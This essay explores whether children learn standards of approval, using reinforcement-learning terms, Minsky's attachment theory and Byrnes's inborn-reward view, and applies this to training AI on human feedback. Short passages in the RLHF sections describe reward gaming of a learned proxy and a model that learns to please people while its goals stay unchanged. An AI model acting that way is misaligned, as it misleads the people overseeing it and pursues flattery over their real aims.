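# Whether standards of approval and disapproval can be learned, and what that means for training AI on human feedback

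## What it means for a standard to be learned

People and animals treat some outcomes as good and others as bad. An evaluative criterion, or standard, is whatever an agent uses to judge an outcome, an action or a goal in this way. Some human standards seem inborn, since babies like milk and dislike pain without being taught. Others, such as the sense that one shouldn't read a sister's diary, differ from family to family, and children seem to pick them up from the adults who raise them. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this involves. Experience may install new standards, or genes may fix the standards while experience only teaches the child what satisfies them. Engineers now train AI systems on human approval and disapproval, and would like to know what lasting effect such training has.

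A four-year-old likes to pull the cat's tail. Several times, her father sees her do it, frowns and tells her off. A month later the cat walks past and she leaves it alone. As far as anyone can tell, she no longer wants to pull its tail. What has changed in her?

She may have just formed a habit of not reaching for the cat. She may expect trouble, in which case she would want to hurt the cat again if she learned that her father would never frown again. The frown may have become bad in itself, as pain is, and would still deter her even if nothing unpleasant ever followed it. Or she may now think that hurting cats is a bad thing to want, and would feel ashamed if she noticed the old urge. In all four cases, she would behave equally well while her father is around.

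### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error from reward and punishment, has separate names for most of the things that might have changed. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner's rule for choosing actions the policy, which is enough on its own to determine behaviour. The reward signal is a single number that the learner receives at each step, and the learner's task is to maximise the total over the long run. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens to the learner into that number. The value function is the learner's own estimate, built up from experience, of how much reward will follow from a situation.

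Reward and value often differ. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has high value because it leads to the drink. Sutton and Barto regard rewards as primary and values as secondary, since a value is only a prediction of reward. Yet the learner chooses by value, because values take account of later rewards as well as immediate ones.

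In these terms, a girl who has only lost a habit has a new policy, one who expects trouble has a new value function, and one for whom the frown is now bad in itself has a new reward function. The scheme doesn't obviously cover the girl who is ashamed of her urge.

These ideas are hard to apply to children. An engineer writes a computer program's reward function, but an animal has to produce reward itself. The taste of an apple reaches its brain as a sensation like any other, and the animal must turn that sensation into reward. Haas takes this problem from the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, who call it the paradox of reward, and she leaves open how the conversion happens. Sutton and Barto doubt that an animal's brain contains a single master reward signal like the number in their equations. So "the child's reward function" is a simplification, but it is useful because it makes anyone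 who claims that a child has learned a standard specify where the change took place.

Psychology has older terms for the same distinction. A primary reinforcer is an event that rewards or punishes without prior learning, such as food or pain. A conditioned reinforcer comes to reward or punish through its link with another reinforcer. Sutton and Barto give the example of money, which people work for only because of what they expect to get with it.

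The classic laboratory case comes from Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who trained dogs to salivate at the sound of a metronome by following the sound with food. As Sutton and Barto retell it, Pavlov's assistant then showed one such dog a black square and followed it with the metronome. After ten rounds the dog salivated at the square, although food had never followed it. The metronome could now train a new response, as food had, but not for long, because the metronome sounded without food in every round with the square. A learned response fades when the reward behind it stops, which psychologists call extinction.

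### A smile and some milk

A short calculation makes both the learning and the fading exact. The simplest rule for learning values from experience is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)]

Here s is the learner's current situation, s' is the next situation, r is the reward received between them, and V(s) is the learner's current estimate of the value of s. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ sets how much later reward counts. At 0 only the immediate reward matters, and values closer to 1 give later reward more weight. Barto, in a separate text also called *Reinforcement Learning*, adds that γ can be 1 where each trial ends after a limited number of steps. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the learner had estimated. The rule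 moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

Suppose a baby's mother always smiles just before she gives him milk. The milk's reward r is 1, α is 0.5, and nothing follows the milk, so V(s') is 0 and γ drops out. The smile's value starts at 0. After the first feed it is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, after the second it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and after the third it is 0.875. Each feed closes half of the remaining gap to 1.

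Then the mother goes on smiling but the milk stops. Now r is 0, the bracket is 0 − 0.875, and the value drops to 0.4375. Two more smiles without milk bring it to about 0.11, a decline called extinction. The baby's reward function stayed the same throughout, giving 1 for milk and 0 for smiles.

A second baby has the same history, but by the time the milk stops, his reward function has changed and gives 1 for the smile itself. When the smile comes without milk, the bracket is 1 − 0.875, so the value goes up a little.

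| Smile | Does milk follow? | Value if only milk is rewarding | Value if the smile itself becomes rewarding after the third feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | yes | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | no | 0.4375 | 0.9375 |
| 5 | no | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 6 | no | 0.11 | 0.98 |

The smile has the same value for both babies as long as the milk keeps coming. Only taking the milk away would tell them apart, and parents usually keep supplying food, warmth and comfort along with their smiles for years. Sutton and Barto note that a conditioned reinforcer keeps working if it is occasionally paired with the original reward, so a child could stay fond of praise throughout childhood even if praise was never part of the reward function.

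The baby can also learn from the smile itself. Suppose that after the milk has stopped, he discovers that waving makes his mother smile. We can treat waving as a separate situation with a starting value of 0, and set γ to 1. The first wave brings no reward, but it leads to a smile worth 0.875, so the value of waving rises to 0.4375. The baby has learned to like waving from a smile alone. But each smile without milk also lowers the smile's own value. The value of waving therefore stays the same on the second round, then falls to 0.33 and 0.22. In the baby with the changed reward function, it instead keeps rising, to 0.69 and 0.83, and approaches 1. Sutton and Barto show the same rise and fall in a simulation of two chained signals, and report that animal experiments also follow this pattern.

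Sutton and Barto divide the TD error into the reward r, which is the primary contribution, and the difference γV(s') − V(s), which is the conditioned one. The learner adds the two, and only their sum drives learning. So when a smile teaches a baby to wave, it makes no difference at that moment whether the smile is itself rewarding or merely predicts a reward.

### Three meanings of "learned standard"

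People who say that a child has learned a standard can therefore mean quite different things.

They may mean a learned prediction: the child has found out what leads to rewards that were fixed all along. The baby's liking for the smile is an example, and so is the girl's good behaviour if she only expects trouble for misbehaving. Hardly anybody denies that children learn in this way. This is also the weakest meaning of the phrase, since the inborn reward function alone determines what is rewarding and the child learns only to predict it.

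They may mean a learned reinforcer, which is an event that started out neutral and can now train new behaviour after its original source is gone. A plain prediction can do this for a few rounds, as the waving shows, so the claim is only interesting if the effect lasts. Haas mentions one way it might last. Besides evolved rewards for things like food and water, people may form "setpoints", targets of their own such as getting married or going to graduate school, and find it rewarding to get closer to them. If people learn such targets, they have learned part of their reward function.

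Lastly, they may mean a standard for goals, by which the agent judges its own wants, including inborn ones. The usual example, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is a drug addict who desires the drug and also desires not to desire it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses this example against theories that infer a person's values from his choices. It also cites a task called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule, and it would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The addict is the better example, because he disapproves of what he wants, while the children may just lack self-control. Even so, a sceptic can reply that the addict's disapproval is itself a prediction of pain and shame, strong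 enough to spoil the craving without ending it. Much of the subject depends on whether a standard for goals is ever more than such a prediction.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing these meanings. The fact that children work hard for praise doesn't show that upbringing has given them a new reward, because a learned prediction would also make them work for it. Nor does tracing a child's love of praise back to milk and cuddles show that it still depends on them, because the origin of a liking doesn't settle what sustains it now. A standard that persists after the disapproval stops may still be a prediction, since the update changes V(s) only when the learner is in s. A girl who never touches the cat again never finds out that her father's frowns have stopped, so her prediction can persist even after he dies.

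Careful writers make this slide too. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. He also holds that such concepts encode the brain's value function. But a value function in the textbook sense only predicts reward, so its estimates fall when the milk stops. The proposal may well be right about people, but it needs a further step in which something that predicts reward becomes rewarding itself, and the mathematics does not supply that step.

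The word "reward" has the same problem. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the slides of a philosophy talk, de Font-Reaulx (2026) points out that theorists use it for both the simple signal that updates the learner and what the learner is ultimately after. If inborn signals fill both roles, then love and science are only roundabout ways of getting food, sex and safety, which many people find hard to believe. If acquired goals fill both, it is unclear how anyone acquires them, since learning a goal seems to require a target to learn towards, and the goal was supposed to be that target. He would assign the two roles to different things.

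Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, also separates the reward function from the learned standard, in his case for artificial learners. He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that the trained agent need not care about reward at all. *Two notions of a goal* makes a similar claim about people, who start life with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. If that is right, a father's frowns could teach his daughter to dislike hurting cats without making her care particularly about frowns. The reward function would then explain how she acquired her standard, but it would not be the standard itself.

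### From children to machines

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system with a reward based on people's judgments of its outputs. Engineers usually train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgments and use its predictions as the reward.

So in RLHF a learned prediction becomes part of a reward function by design, while it is uncertain whether this step happens in children. The risk is that a reward built from people's judgments can mix means with ends, since people often approve of something because they believe it will lead to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a simple case in which even a slight mixture makes the trained agent perform badly by the standard people hold. The case doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. *Defining and Characterizing Reward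 Gaming* gives a related warning that an agent optimising a learned stand-in for the true reward may, for instance, ignore side effects.

There are four main views about the child herself. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's theory is that children take their goals from the people they are attached to, whose praise and blame change what a child wants as well as how she pursues it. A rival view is that the inborn reward function remains the final standard for life, so whatever parents teach is ultimately a prediction of inborn rewards. A third view is that the genes must already have supplied a good deal before anyone can teach a child values. The fourth is that praise and blame are information, so the girl learns something about cats, or about her father, from his frown and decides for herself what to make of it.

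## The view that children take their goals from the people they are attached to

Small children care a great deal about what their parents think of them, and much less about what strangers think. Several theories trace a child's values to this difference. The simplest come from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains behaviour by past rewards and punishments. These theories rely only on the kind of learning by which a baby comes to like a smile because it comes before milk.

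### How a parent's face becomes a reward

Harlow (1958), in *Nature of Love*, described a view common among psychologists and sociologists at the time, that people's basic motives are bodily drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that all other motives, including love, derive from these. On this view, a baby comes to love his mother because she is repeatedly there when his hunger or pain goes away.

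The psychologist Neal Miller and the sociologist John Dollard turned this idea into a general theory of personality. EBSCO's *Neal E. Miller and John Dollard's S-R theory* lists its four parts: a drive moves the learner to act, a cue triggers a response, and reinforcement strengthens the link between cue and response. When a hungry baby sees his mother, cries and gets milk, her face is the cue. Because her face, voice and good mood repeatedly accompany milk and comfort, they become conditioned reinforcers. Sidney Bijou and Donald Baer later built a theory of child development on similar principles, which they took largely from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner.

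Skinner called approval a "generalized" conditioned reinforcer. In a passage from *Verbal Behavior* reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he wrote that approval may be only a nod or a smile, but it comes from someone who supplies many different rewards. That variety could make approval unusually durable. Suppose a mother's smile leads equally often to milk, a cuddle or a game, each worth 1 to her baby. The smile is then worth about 1. If the milk stops, a third of her smiles lead to nothing, and the smile's value settles at around two thirds rather than zero. So approval could keep much of its value as a child grows up and his parents do different things for him.

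The part of this story about food is probably wrong, at least for monkeys. Harlow and Zimmerman (1959), in *Affectional responses in the infant monkey*, gave infant monkeys artificial mothers made of wire or covered in cloth. Over 165 days the monkeys clearly preferred the cloth mother, whichever one gave them milk. Those fed by the wire mother didn't become more responsive to her as they got older, despite many chances to connect her with milk. Harlow (1959), in *Love in Infant Monkeys*, concluded that the comfort of contact matters a great deal and nursing hardly at all. A behaviourist can reply that soft touch is also rewarding from birth, so a mother's face could become rewarding through cuddling instead. The experiment doesn't settle whether her approval could become rewarding this way, because the cloth mothers couldn't show approval.

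Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, defends a modern version of this view, in which approval and disapproval work as reinforcers and punishers. Cadenas argues that they could acquire this power without a special adaptation, because a caregiver's moods are correlated with what happens to the child. Before birth, a mother's emotional state affects the hormones and nutrients that reach the fetus. Afterwards, caregivers supply food, warmth and touch, but may shout when upset. Babies can learn these regularities early through general-purpose learning. They then come to judge events by their parents' feelings as well as their own. Eventually the child values approval for its own sake, although nobody is born valuing it.

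The last step is doubtful. Cadenas compares happy parents to chocolate, which we taste, enjoy and learn is good. But we learn only that a brown bar will taste sweet. If every bar tasted of soap from now on, we would soon lose interest in the sight of one. So the comparison supports only a learned prediction, while Cadenas needs a learned reinforcer. The older behaviourist accounts have the same gap between prediction and reinforcer.

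### Carol and the mud

In behaviourist theories, a child finds out that approval is good and then learns to do what earns it. Marvin Minsky thought that approval from someone the child is attached to could also change what the child wants. His example in *Attachments and Goals* (2002), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, is Carol, a girl pretending to bake a cake out of mud.

At first Carol is alone. She tries to scoop mud into a cup with a fork, but it slips through. Then she tries a spoon, which works, and she is pleased. Next time she will use the spoon.

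In a second version, a stranger tells Carol she is being naughty. Carol is frightened and runs to find her mother. She has learned nothing about cups and spoons, and probably still likes mud, but she will avoid that place in future.

In the third version, her mother scolds her for making a disgraceful mess. Carol is ashamed and cries. According to Minsky, she now learns that playing with mud was a bad thing to want. If her mother had praised her, she would have felt proud, and the game would have become more important to her.

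*Attachment-Learning*, a section of Minsky's earlier book *The Society of Mind*, states the contrast more exactly. Ordinary success and failure change the child's methods. A frightening stranger changes how she describes the situation, and she learns not to pursue her goal in places like this one. A scolding from someone she is attached to changes the goal itself, and she concludes, "I ought not to want to achieve that goal at all!"

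Minsky argues that people can learn subgoals, which are goals that serve other goals, by ordinary trial and error, but that they must get their highest goals in some other way. In the later version of *Attachments and Goals*, he defines wanting something as having an active mental process that works to reduce the difference between the present situation and the desired one. Carol wants a full cup and has an empty one, and using a spoon reduces the difference. Her success connects "use spoon" to "fill cup" as a subgoal. She can acquire thousands of subgoals this way over the years, but each will serve something she already wanted. Minsky proposes that people get their highest goals through pride and shame. Praise raises the child's current goal above others and makes it seem respectable, while blame lowers it.

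This view concerns standards for goals, the strongest of the three meanings of "learned standard". Minsky's Carol resembles the girl who would feel ashamed if she noticed her old urge to pull the cat's tail.

Minsky also has an imaginary student raise a good objection. If Carol already wants her mother's approval, and playing with mud wins it, then playing with mud becomes a subgoal of getting approval, and the explanation reduces to trial and error. Minsky doesn't answer the objection in the draft, and *Attachment-Learning Elevates Goals*, the corresponding section of *The Emotion Machine*, leaves it out.

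This objection deserved a reply, because Minsky's case for a separate kind of learning rests on the claim that trial and error can't teach children new goals. He could have replied that the two accounts lead us to expect different behaviour. If Carol plays with mud only to please her mother, she should lose interest once she learns that her mother no longer cares, but if praise has made it a goal of her own, she should keep playing. That would be a fair test, but Minsky reports no such observation.

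### Why a stranger's praise shouldn't count

Minsky calls a person whose praise can change a child's goals an "imprimer", from imprinting, the process by which some young animals learn to stay close to their parents. He chose the word because "parent" is too narrow, since a grandparent or nurse may play the role, and "caregiver" is misleading, since children also become attached to people who don't look after them. *Imprimers*, also from *The Emotion Machine*, defines "impriming" as a way of learning new values that works only when an imprimer is present.

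He pictures the mechanism as an AND gate, a device with two inputs that acts only when both are on. One input detects praise, and the other detects an imprimer. A stranger's praise may please Carol without changing what she wants, because the imprimer input is off. If her mother is present but doesn't praise her, the praise input is off.

Minsky gives an evolutionary reason for the second input. If praise alone could change a child's goals, any stranger could make her do anything by changing what she wants. Strangers often don't share her interests, whereas her parents mostly do, because evolution favours the genes of parents who promote their children's welfare. Children who could resist strangers' praise would therefore have been more likely to survive.

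Minsky's student replies that he isn't immune to compliments, even from people he doesn't respect. Minsky concedes the point and says that attachment-based learning, if it exists, is only part of the explanation. He also admits that he knows of no brain research that has found the machinery for it. His argument shows why such a gate would be useful, but it doesn't show that people have one.

*The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* offers some evidence that it matters who approves. It describes student experimenters who tried to condition other people by reacting to what they did. The successful ones seemed to be better-looking, more mature and more prestigious, which suggested that the method worked when the subject "cared" about the experimenter. But this was a casual impression, and "cared" meant only that the subject noticed and responded. When a new procedure forced subjects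 to respond to the signals, failures became much rarer, so prestige may simply have made people pay attention.

If there is a gate, it matters whom it lets through. Minsky follows the psychiatrist John Bowlby, who found that infants can become attached to people who have never met their physical needs, including other children. Bowlby cites a study by Schaffer and Emerson, in which the best predictors of whom a child became attached to were how quickly a person responded to the child and how intensely the two interacted. Minsky concludes that parents should look closely at their children's most attentive friends.

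The gate that Minsky describes protects a child from strangers only until the child becomes attached to them, and someone who responds quickly and intensely to a child doesn't necessarily have good intentions. Minsky notes that badly mistreated children and monkeys may remain attached to those who abuse them. Adults can be misled too. He writes that cults first separate recruits from their families and friends, then supply a new saint or prophet to become attached to. Preachers and celebrities may produce a weaker version of the effect by making each listener feel that someone important is talking to her personally.

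### Parents who aren't there

Older children also behave well when nobody is watching. Minsky explains this with what he calls an internal imprimer. To foresee how her mother would react, Carol has to build a mental model of her. If this model can switch on the gate's second input, as her mother's presence does, imagined praise can raise a goal and imagined blame can lower one. The feelings are weaker than when her mother is in the room, but they let Carol judge goals her mother has never heard of. Minsky thinks this is what we ordinarily call conscience.

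This kind of conscience depends partly on predicting what another person would feel, but not necessarily on expecting punishment. Minsky quotes Aristotle's view that a person who feels shame recoils from the disgrace itself, whatever its consequences. If Carol is certain that her mother will never find out about the mud and still can't enjoy it, an internal imprimer would explain her reaction, but fear of getting into trouble would not.

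A child with several imprimers may end up with several conflicting models. Minsky wonders whether this would enrich her personality or leave her unable to form a coherent picture of herself, and says this question has not been well studied. He thinks people with consistent aims have an advantage, because they waste less effort on conflicting goals and can predict their own behavior.

### How approval spreads norms

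Cadenas uses approval to explain how whole societies acquire their standards. The most influential theorists of cultural evolution, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, have said little about reinforcement, because they think of it as something that individuals do alone and at great risk. A person who learns that a mushroom is poisonous by eating it may die, and a farmer whose crop fails may never know whether the cause was the seed, the soil or the weather.

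Approval and disapproval make such lessons safer and faster. A child who is scolded for picking a poisonous mushroom is upset but survives. An experienced farmer can show displeasure while the learner is still planting, so the learner doesn't have to wait a year to see the result. Approval is also valuable in itself to people who live in groups. Those who move around in search of food can carry few possessions, so a good reputation may be the most valuable thing they have.

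The argument requires that the people who approve can be trusted. A rival might deliberately praise a bad farming technique, but a father has no reason to teach his son one. Cadenas suggests that early human groups met this condition well enough. He draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that our ancestors were cooperating as early as 1.8 million years ago. Everyone in a group hunt is present when the meat is divided, so anyone who takes too much is seen and makes enemies. Parents therefore have good reason to teach their children to share fairly, and children have good reason to care what their parents think.

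Approval can spread standards whose benefits nobody understands. Cadenas borrows Henrich's example of farmers in Kalimantan who watch birds for omens of where to sow. Left to their own judgment, the farmers tend to choose recently flooded land, believing it won't flood again soon, or land where others have had good harvests, although the soil needs rest. Following the omens in effect makes their choice random, which avoids both mistakes. A failed harvest doesn't discredit the method, because people can blame a badly performed ritual. Cadenas adds that neighbours approve of consulting the omens and discourage alternatives, so few people try anything else.

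Cadenas leaves it to formal models and experiments to show whether approval is strong enough to keep such practices going. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) gives some support with a model in which reinforcing norms readily creates and maintains arbitrary differences between cultures, whereas copying the most successful behavior can preserve only differences that suit the environment. If real societies work the same way, approval will preserve useless standards about as well as useful ones.

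Cadenas uses "norm" to mean only a standard or rule that describes a regularity in behaviour. People need not represent the norm in their heads, and may follow it because others keep approving. A learned prediction is therefore enough to account for the norms themselves, although Cadenas makes the stronger claim that people learn to value approval for its own sake.

Minsky's theory leads to a different prediction about what happens when approval stops. Cadenas mentions advice from Steven Hassan, a former cult member, to get relatives away from the cult so they can see how irrational their beliefs were. Cadenas explains that separation removes the social validation that sustained those beliefs, which would be extinction. If Minsky is right, some former members should feel their leader's disapproval even after they leave, because they still have a mental model of him. Hassan's advice isn't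 enough to tell which explanation is right, since some people may recover quickly while others feel guilty for years.

### Does Carol inherit her standards after all?

Carol didn't learn to feel shame in front of her mother. If Minsky is right, she was born with the capacity to become attached to people and to give her goals more or less importance when they praise or blame her. A critic could say that she inherited one standard, to want whatever the people she loves want her to want, and that all her other standards are applications of it.

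Minsky accepts that the machinery is inborn. He compares an imprimer's praise to what the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen called an "innate releasing mechanism", an inborn trigger for a built-in response. He suggests that this machinery evolved through the Baldwin effect, in which evolution comes to favour genes that support useful learned behaviour. But he denies that the goals are inborn. Newly hatched geese, for example, inherit a tendency to follow the first large moving object they see, but their genes don't specify which object. It is usually a parent but can be a cardboard box, a red balloon or the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. In the same way, with the same genes but a mother who admired mud cakes, Carol could have come to take pride in making them.

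This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Carol's dislike of mud must be inherited. It doesn't fully answer the critic, who can say that the dislike is only her prediction of what her mother would approve of. The dislike would have to outlast the attachment to show that it is more than a prediction. Suppose Carol grows up, quarrels with her mother and no longer cares what her mother thinks. If she still finds it shameful to play in the mud, her standard no longer depends on her mother's approval, though by then it might depend on a husband's or a friend's.

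Researchers also disagree about how much of the mechanism is inherited. Cadenas's account requires only general-purpose learning and some inborn likes and dislikes, such as a liking for warmth. Castro, Castro-Nogueira and Toro (2024), in *Teaching and the origin of the normativity*, hold that people have an innate understanding of norms from an early age. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list reinforcement learning as one of several proposed explanations, alongside specialised inborn adaptations.

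Minsky's own theory seems to need more than a gate. When Carol's mother complains about the mess and about Carol's clothes and face, Carol has to work out whether the bad goal was playing with mud, getting dirty or wandering off, and the gate doesn't help her do that. Minsky also quotes the psychologist Michael Lewis, who says that people can feel shame or pride only if they already have a set of standards. If so, Carol must have some standards before the first scolding can shame her, and she can't have learned those through shame.

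### What to expect from a machine trained on approval

A child may need years of being fed and cuddled before approval becomes rewarding. In RLHF, engineers make predicted approval the reward from the start, so the behaviourists' account of how approval becomes rewarding isn't needed. Minsky's account is more relevant. His gate has two inputs, approval and the presence of someone the learner is attached to. An ordinary reward model supplies only the first, as a score for how much people would approve.

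Without an attachment, approval may only teach a machine better methods, as ordinary success does. The machine would become skilled at pleasing people while its goals stayed the same. Alternatively, approval may change its goals anyway. Its values would then depend on whoever supplied the feedback, like those of the child whom Minsky feared any stranger could reprogram.

Giving an AI something like a child's attachment would help only if the AI became attached to the right people. Children seem to become attached to whoever responds to them quickly and intensely, which works reasonably well because these people are usually their parents. For a chatbot, the people who respond this way could be any of its users. Its designers would have to decide whose approval should count, and find some substitute for the shared interests that make a parent's approval worth learning from.

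Minsky describes a programmer who faced a similar choice, though it involved opponents' play and not their approval. In the 1950s, Minsky's friend Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote a checkers program that learned from experience. It tended to improve when it played strong opponents and get worse when it played weak ones. Once the program was very good, Samuel had to turn its learning off, and in the end he let it play only against the records of master-level championship games.

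## The view that an inborn reward function remains the judge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, holds a view similar to the critic's that Carol inherited her standards. He thinks people inherit dozens of standards in the form of a reward function that upbringing doesn't change. One makes it pleasant when people we like think well of us. If he is right, Carol was born disliking her mother's displeasure, and the scolding taught her only that playing with mud causes it.

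### What the genes supply

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts life with random settings and learns from experience. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genes specify. It sends the reward signals that train the rest of the brain, for example when a hungry person eats or when something hurts.

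*Social drives 1* (2025) explains how such signals lead people to want things. If a concept is active in someone's mind just before a reward arrives, the concept itself comes to seem good. Byrnes gives a nap and world peace as examples of things he wants, and says that people want such things as ends in themselves. But a desire lasts only while it goes on predicting reward, so it behaves more like a prediction than a new standard. If someone finds an activity she likes thoroughly miserable and embarrassing, she may try it once more, but probably not ten times more. Her desire fades, as the baby's liking for the smile did when the milk stopped.

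Byrnes thinks people choose according to whether the thought of an action appeals to them when it comes to mind, rather than by adding up future rewards. Someone might expect cocaine to bring her a great deal of pleasure and still not take it, because she finds the thought of taking it repulsive.

### Friends and idols

Byrnes traces much of our concern for other people to one hypothetical circuit in the Steering Subsystem. Its effect depends on whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about us.

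| | She isn't thinking about me | She is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| I see her as a friend | Sympathy Reward: I want her to be happy | Approval Reward: I want her to think well of me |
| I see her as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want her to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with her |

The signal is stronger when the other person seems important. Byrnes thinks that bodily arousal, such as the jolt people feel when someone looks them in the eye, tracks importance and multiplies the reward. Approval therefore counts most when it comes from "friends and idols", people we like who matter to us. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, because they find seventeen-year-olds impressive.

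Minsky's gate is either open or shut, and only attachment opens it. Byrnes's circuit allows for degrees, so a stranger's compliment can have a small effect and a celebrity's a large one. This fits Minsky's student, who admitted he wasn't immune to compliments. It also means a mother can lose influence over her daughter without a quarrel, because the daughter meets people who impress her more.

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant for us, so we try to relieve it. But we can also end the unpleasantness by looking away, persuading ourselves that she is fine, or starting to see her as an enemy. Byrnes is more puzzled that anyone keeps paying attention than that people look away. He suggests that Approval Reward is part of the reason, since it is pleasant to imagine that others see us as compassionate.

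He derives several other familiar motives from Approval Reward. Someone who wants her friends to feel good about her will want credit for helping them and will try to avoid blame. She will also want them to admire her, which is why people seek prestige. She will follow whatever norms they admire, whether that means being honest, skateboarding well or wearing baggy jeans. Teenagers who rebel against their parents' norms have usually adopted someone else's.

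### Approval when nobody is there

Byrnes has to explain how approval can be rewarding when Carol's mother isn't in the room. He starts with the fear of spiders. Genes can wire a brain to react to the sight of a big spider, but not to detect one hidden behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider triggered punishment, a frightened person could close her eyes and feel better, and she would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. Byrnes proposes that the reward function itself relies on learned predictions. Because these respond similarly to the thought of a nearby spider and the sight of one, the thought can trigger a real punishment signal. In the same way, imagining a friend's admiration can trigger a real reward.

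This reward is weaker than actual praise, but people can have it whenever they like. Byrnes guesses that a typical person turns to it about ten thousand times a day, mostly without noticing, and that this is what we call pride. When someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it. He now thinks he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph as he rereads it.

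Pride could also explain how people carry out long plans. If a woman saving for three months to buy a car is proud of her plan, and perhaps tells her friends how it is going, she gets some of her reward straight away, even though she seems to be suffering now for a benefit later.

Byrnes uses the same idea to explain standards for goals. Suppose a man likes reading in bed and also likes walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, he will see walking as what he really wants and complain that he is addicted to his book. If they admire the well-read, he will blame his restlessness for keeping him from reading. According to Byrnes, we think about ourselves partly by imagining how we look from outside, so the thought "I am someone who wants this" feels good when our friends would admire us for wanting it. On this account, the addict who wishes he didn't want the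 drug and the girl who is ashamed of her urge to pull the cat's tail are responding to an imagined audience.

This view is a serious rival to Minsky's theory because it uses ordinary reward to explain what Minsky thought trial and error couldn't. The two theories also differ about what happens when the audience changes. If the man leaves his walking friends for bookish ones, Byrnes would expect him to eventually change his mind about which desire is really his. On Minsky's theory, a goal that someone has already raised could keep its status.

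A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people feel guilty about things they are sure nobody will ever discover. Byrnes replies that a belief doesn't immediately remove a feeling. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, for example, may be anxious even though she knows it can't get out. This reasonably explains guilt that lingers for a while, but it is less convincing for guilt that stays strong for decades in someone who has never come close to being caught.

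The spider example also complicates the claim that the reward function is inborn. If the reward function relies on learned predictions, experience changes which events produce reward, and by the textbook definition that is a change in the reward function. Byrnes can still say that the underlying rule, that it is good when someone I like feels good about me, is inborn, but a child has to learn whom to like and how to tell what those people feel.

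### Two stories about childhood

*Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* contrasts two accounts of whether what parents teach a child by praise and blame will last. In one, a girl learns certain patterns of thought and behaviour in childhood and is stuck with them for life. In the other, she never stops learning. With her parents, she gradually settles into whatever best satisfies her inborn rewards there, and she does the same with her friends and later in adult life.

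Byrnes believes the continuous-learning account. Throughout his childhood, driving a car was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him, and once he was old enough he started driving without a second thought. This is a good example of a rule that lapses, but parents present driving as something for later and lying as wrong at any age. A child may well learn these two kinds of rule differently.

His other evidence is mixed. He relies most on twin and adoption studies, which he reads as showing that the effects of parenting fade when children grow up. He also points out that people can have very different personalities with their families and with their friends, as continuous learning predicts. Finally, he mentions cultural changes such as the spread of mobile phones and the acceptance of gay marriage in the United States. Phones are weak evidence, since someone with fixed standards would still buy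 a useful new device. Gay marriage is a better example because many people changed their moral views, although some of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones.

Byrnes accepts that some learning does get stuck. Childhood accents often last for life, and phobias can too. But he thinks life does a lot of "shaking the jar": when people move, change jobs or fall in love, they try out other ways of thinking and behaving, at least a little, and keep the ones that suit their inborn rewards. A reader of the essay replied that the range of possibilities is so large that moving from one part of it to another might take more than a lifetime.

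Both may be right about different habits. Someone from a religious family who moves to a big city will probably find out what it is like to live among atheists, but a new job is unlikely to prompt anyone to try pulling a cat's tail again.

### Why praise is a weak tool

Byrnes thinks parents control only a small share of the rewards, even during childhood. Suppose a boy enjoys thinking defiant thoughts. He might have three thousand of them a day, and each brings its own reward, immediately and without fail. His parents can't see his thoughts, so they can't reward the obedient ones or punish the defiant ones. They praise him only a few times a day, perhaps just after he has secretly done something they would hate, and he may find the praise annoying. So he will learn whatever is most rewarding around his parents, which may be quite different from what they want him to learn.

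The numbers are only illustrative, and Byrnes admits that nobody knows what inborn reward could make defiance enjoyable. His later account of pride also weakens the argument. If a child imagines other people's reactions thousands of times a day, and some of those people are his parents, their approval does affect his private thoughts. Byrnes could reply that parents don't choose whom their son imagines. A four-year-old may picture his mother, but by thirteen he is more likely to picture the older boys at school.

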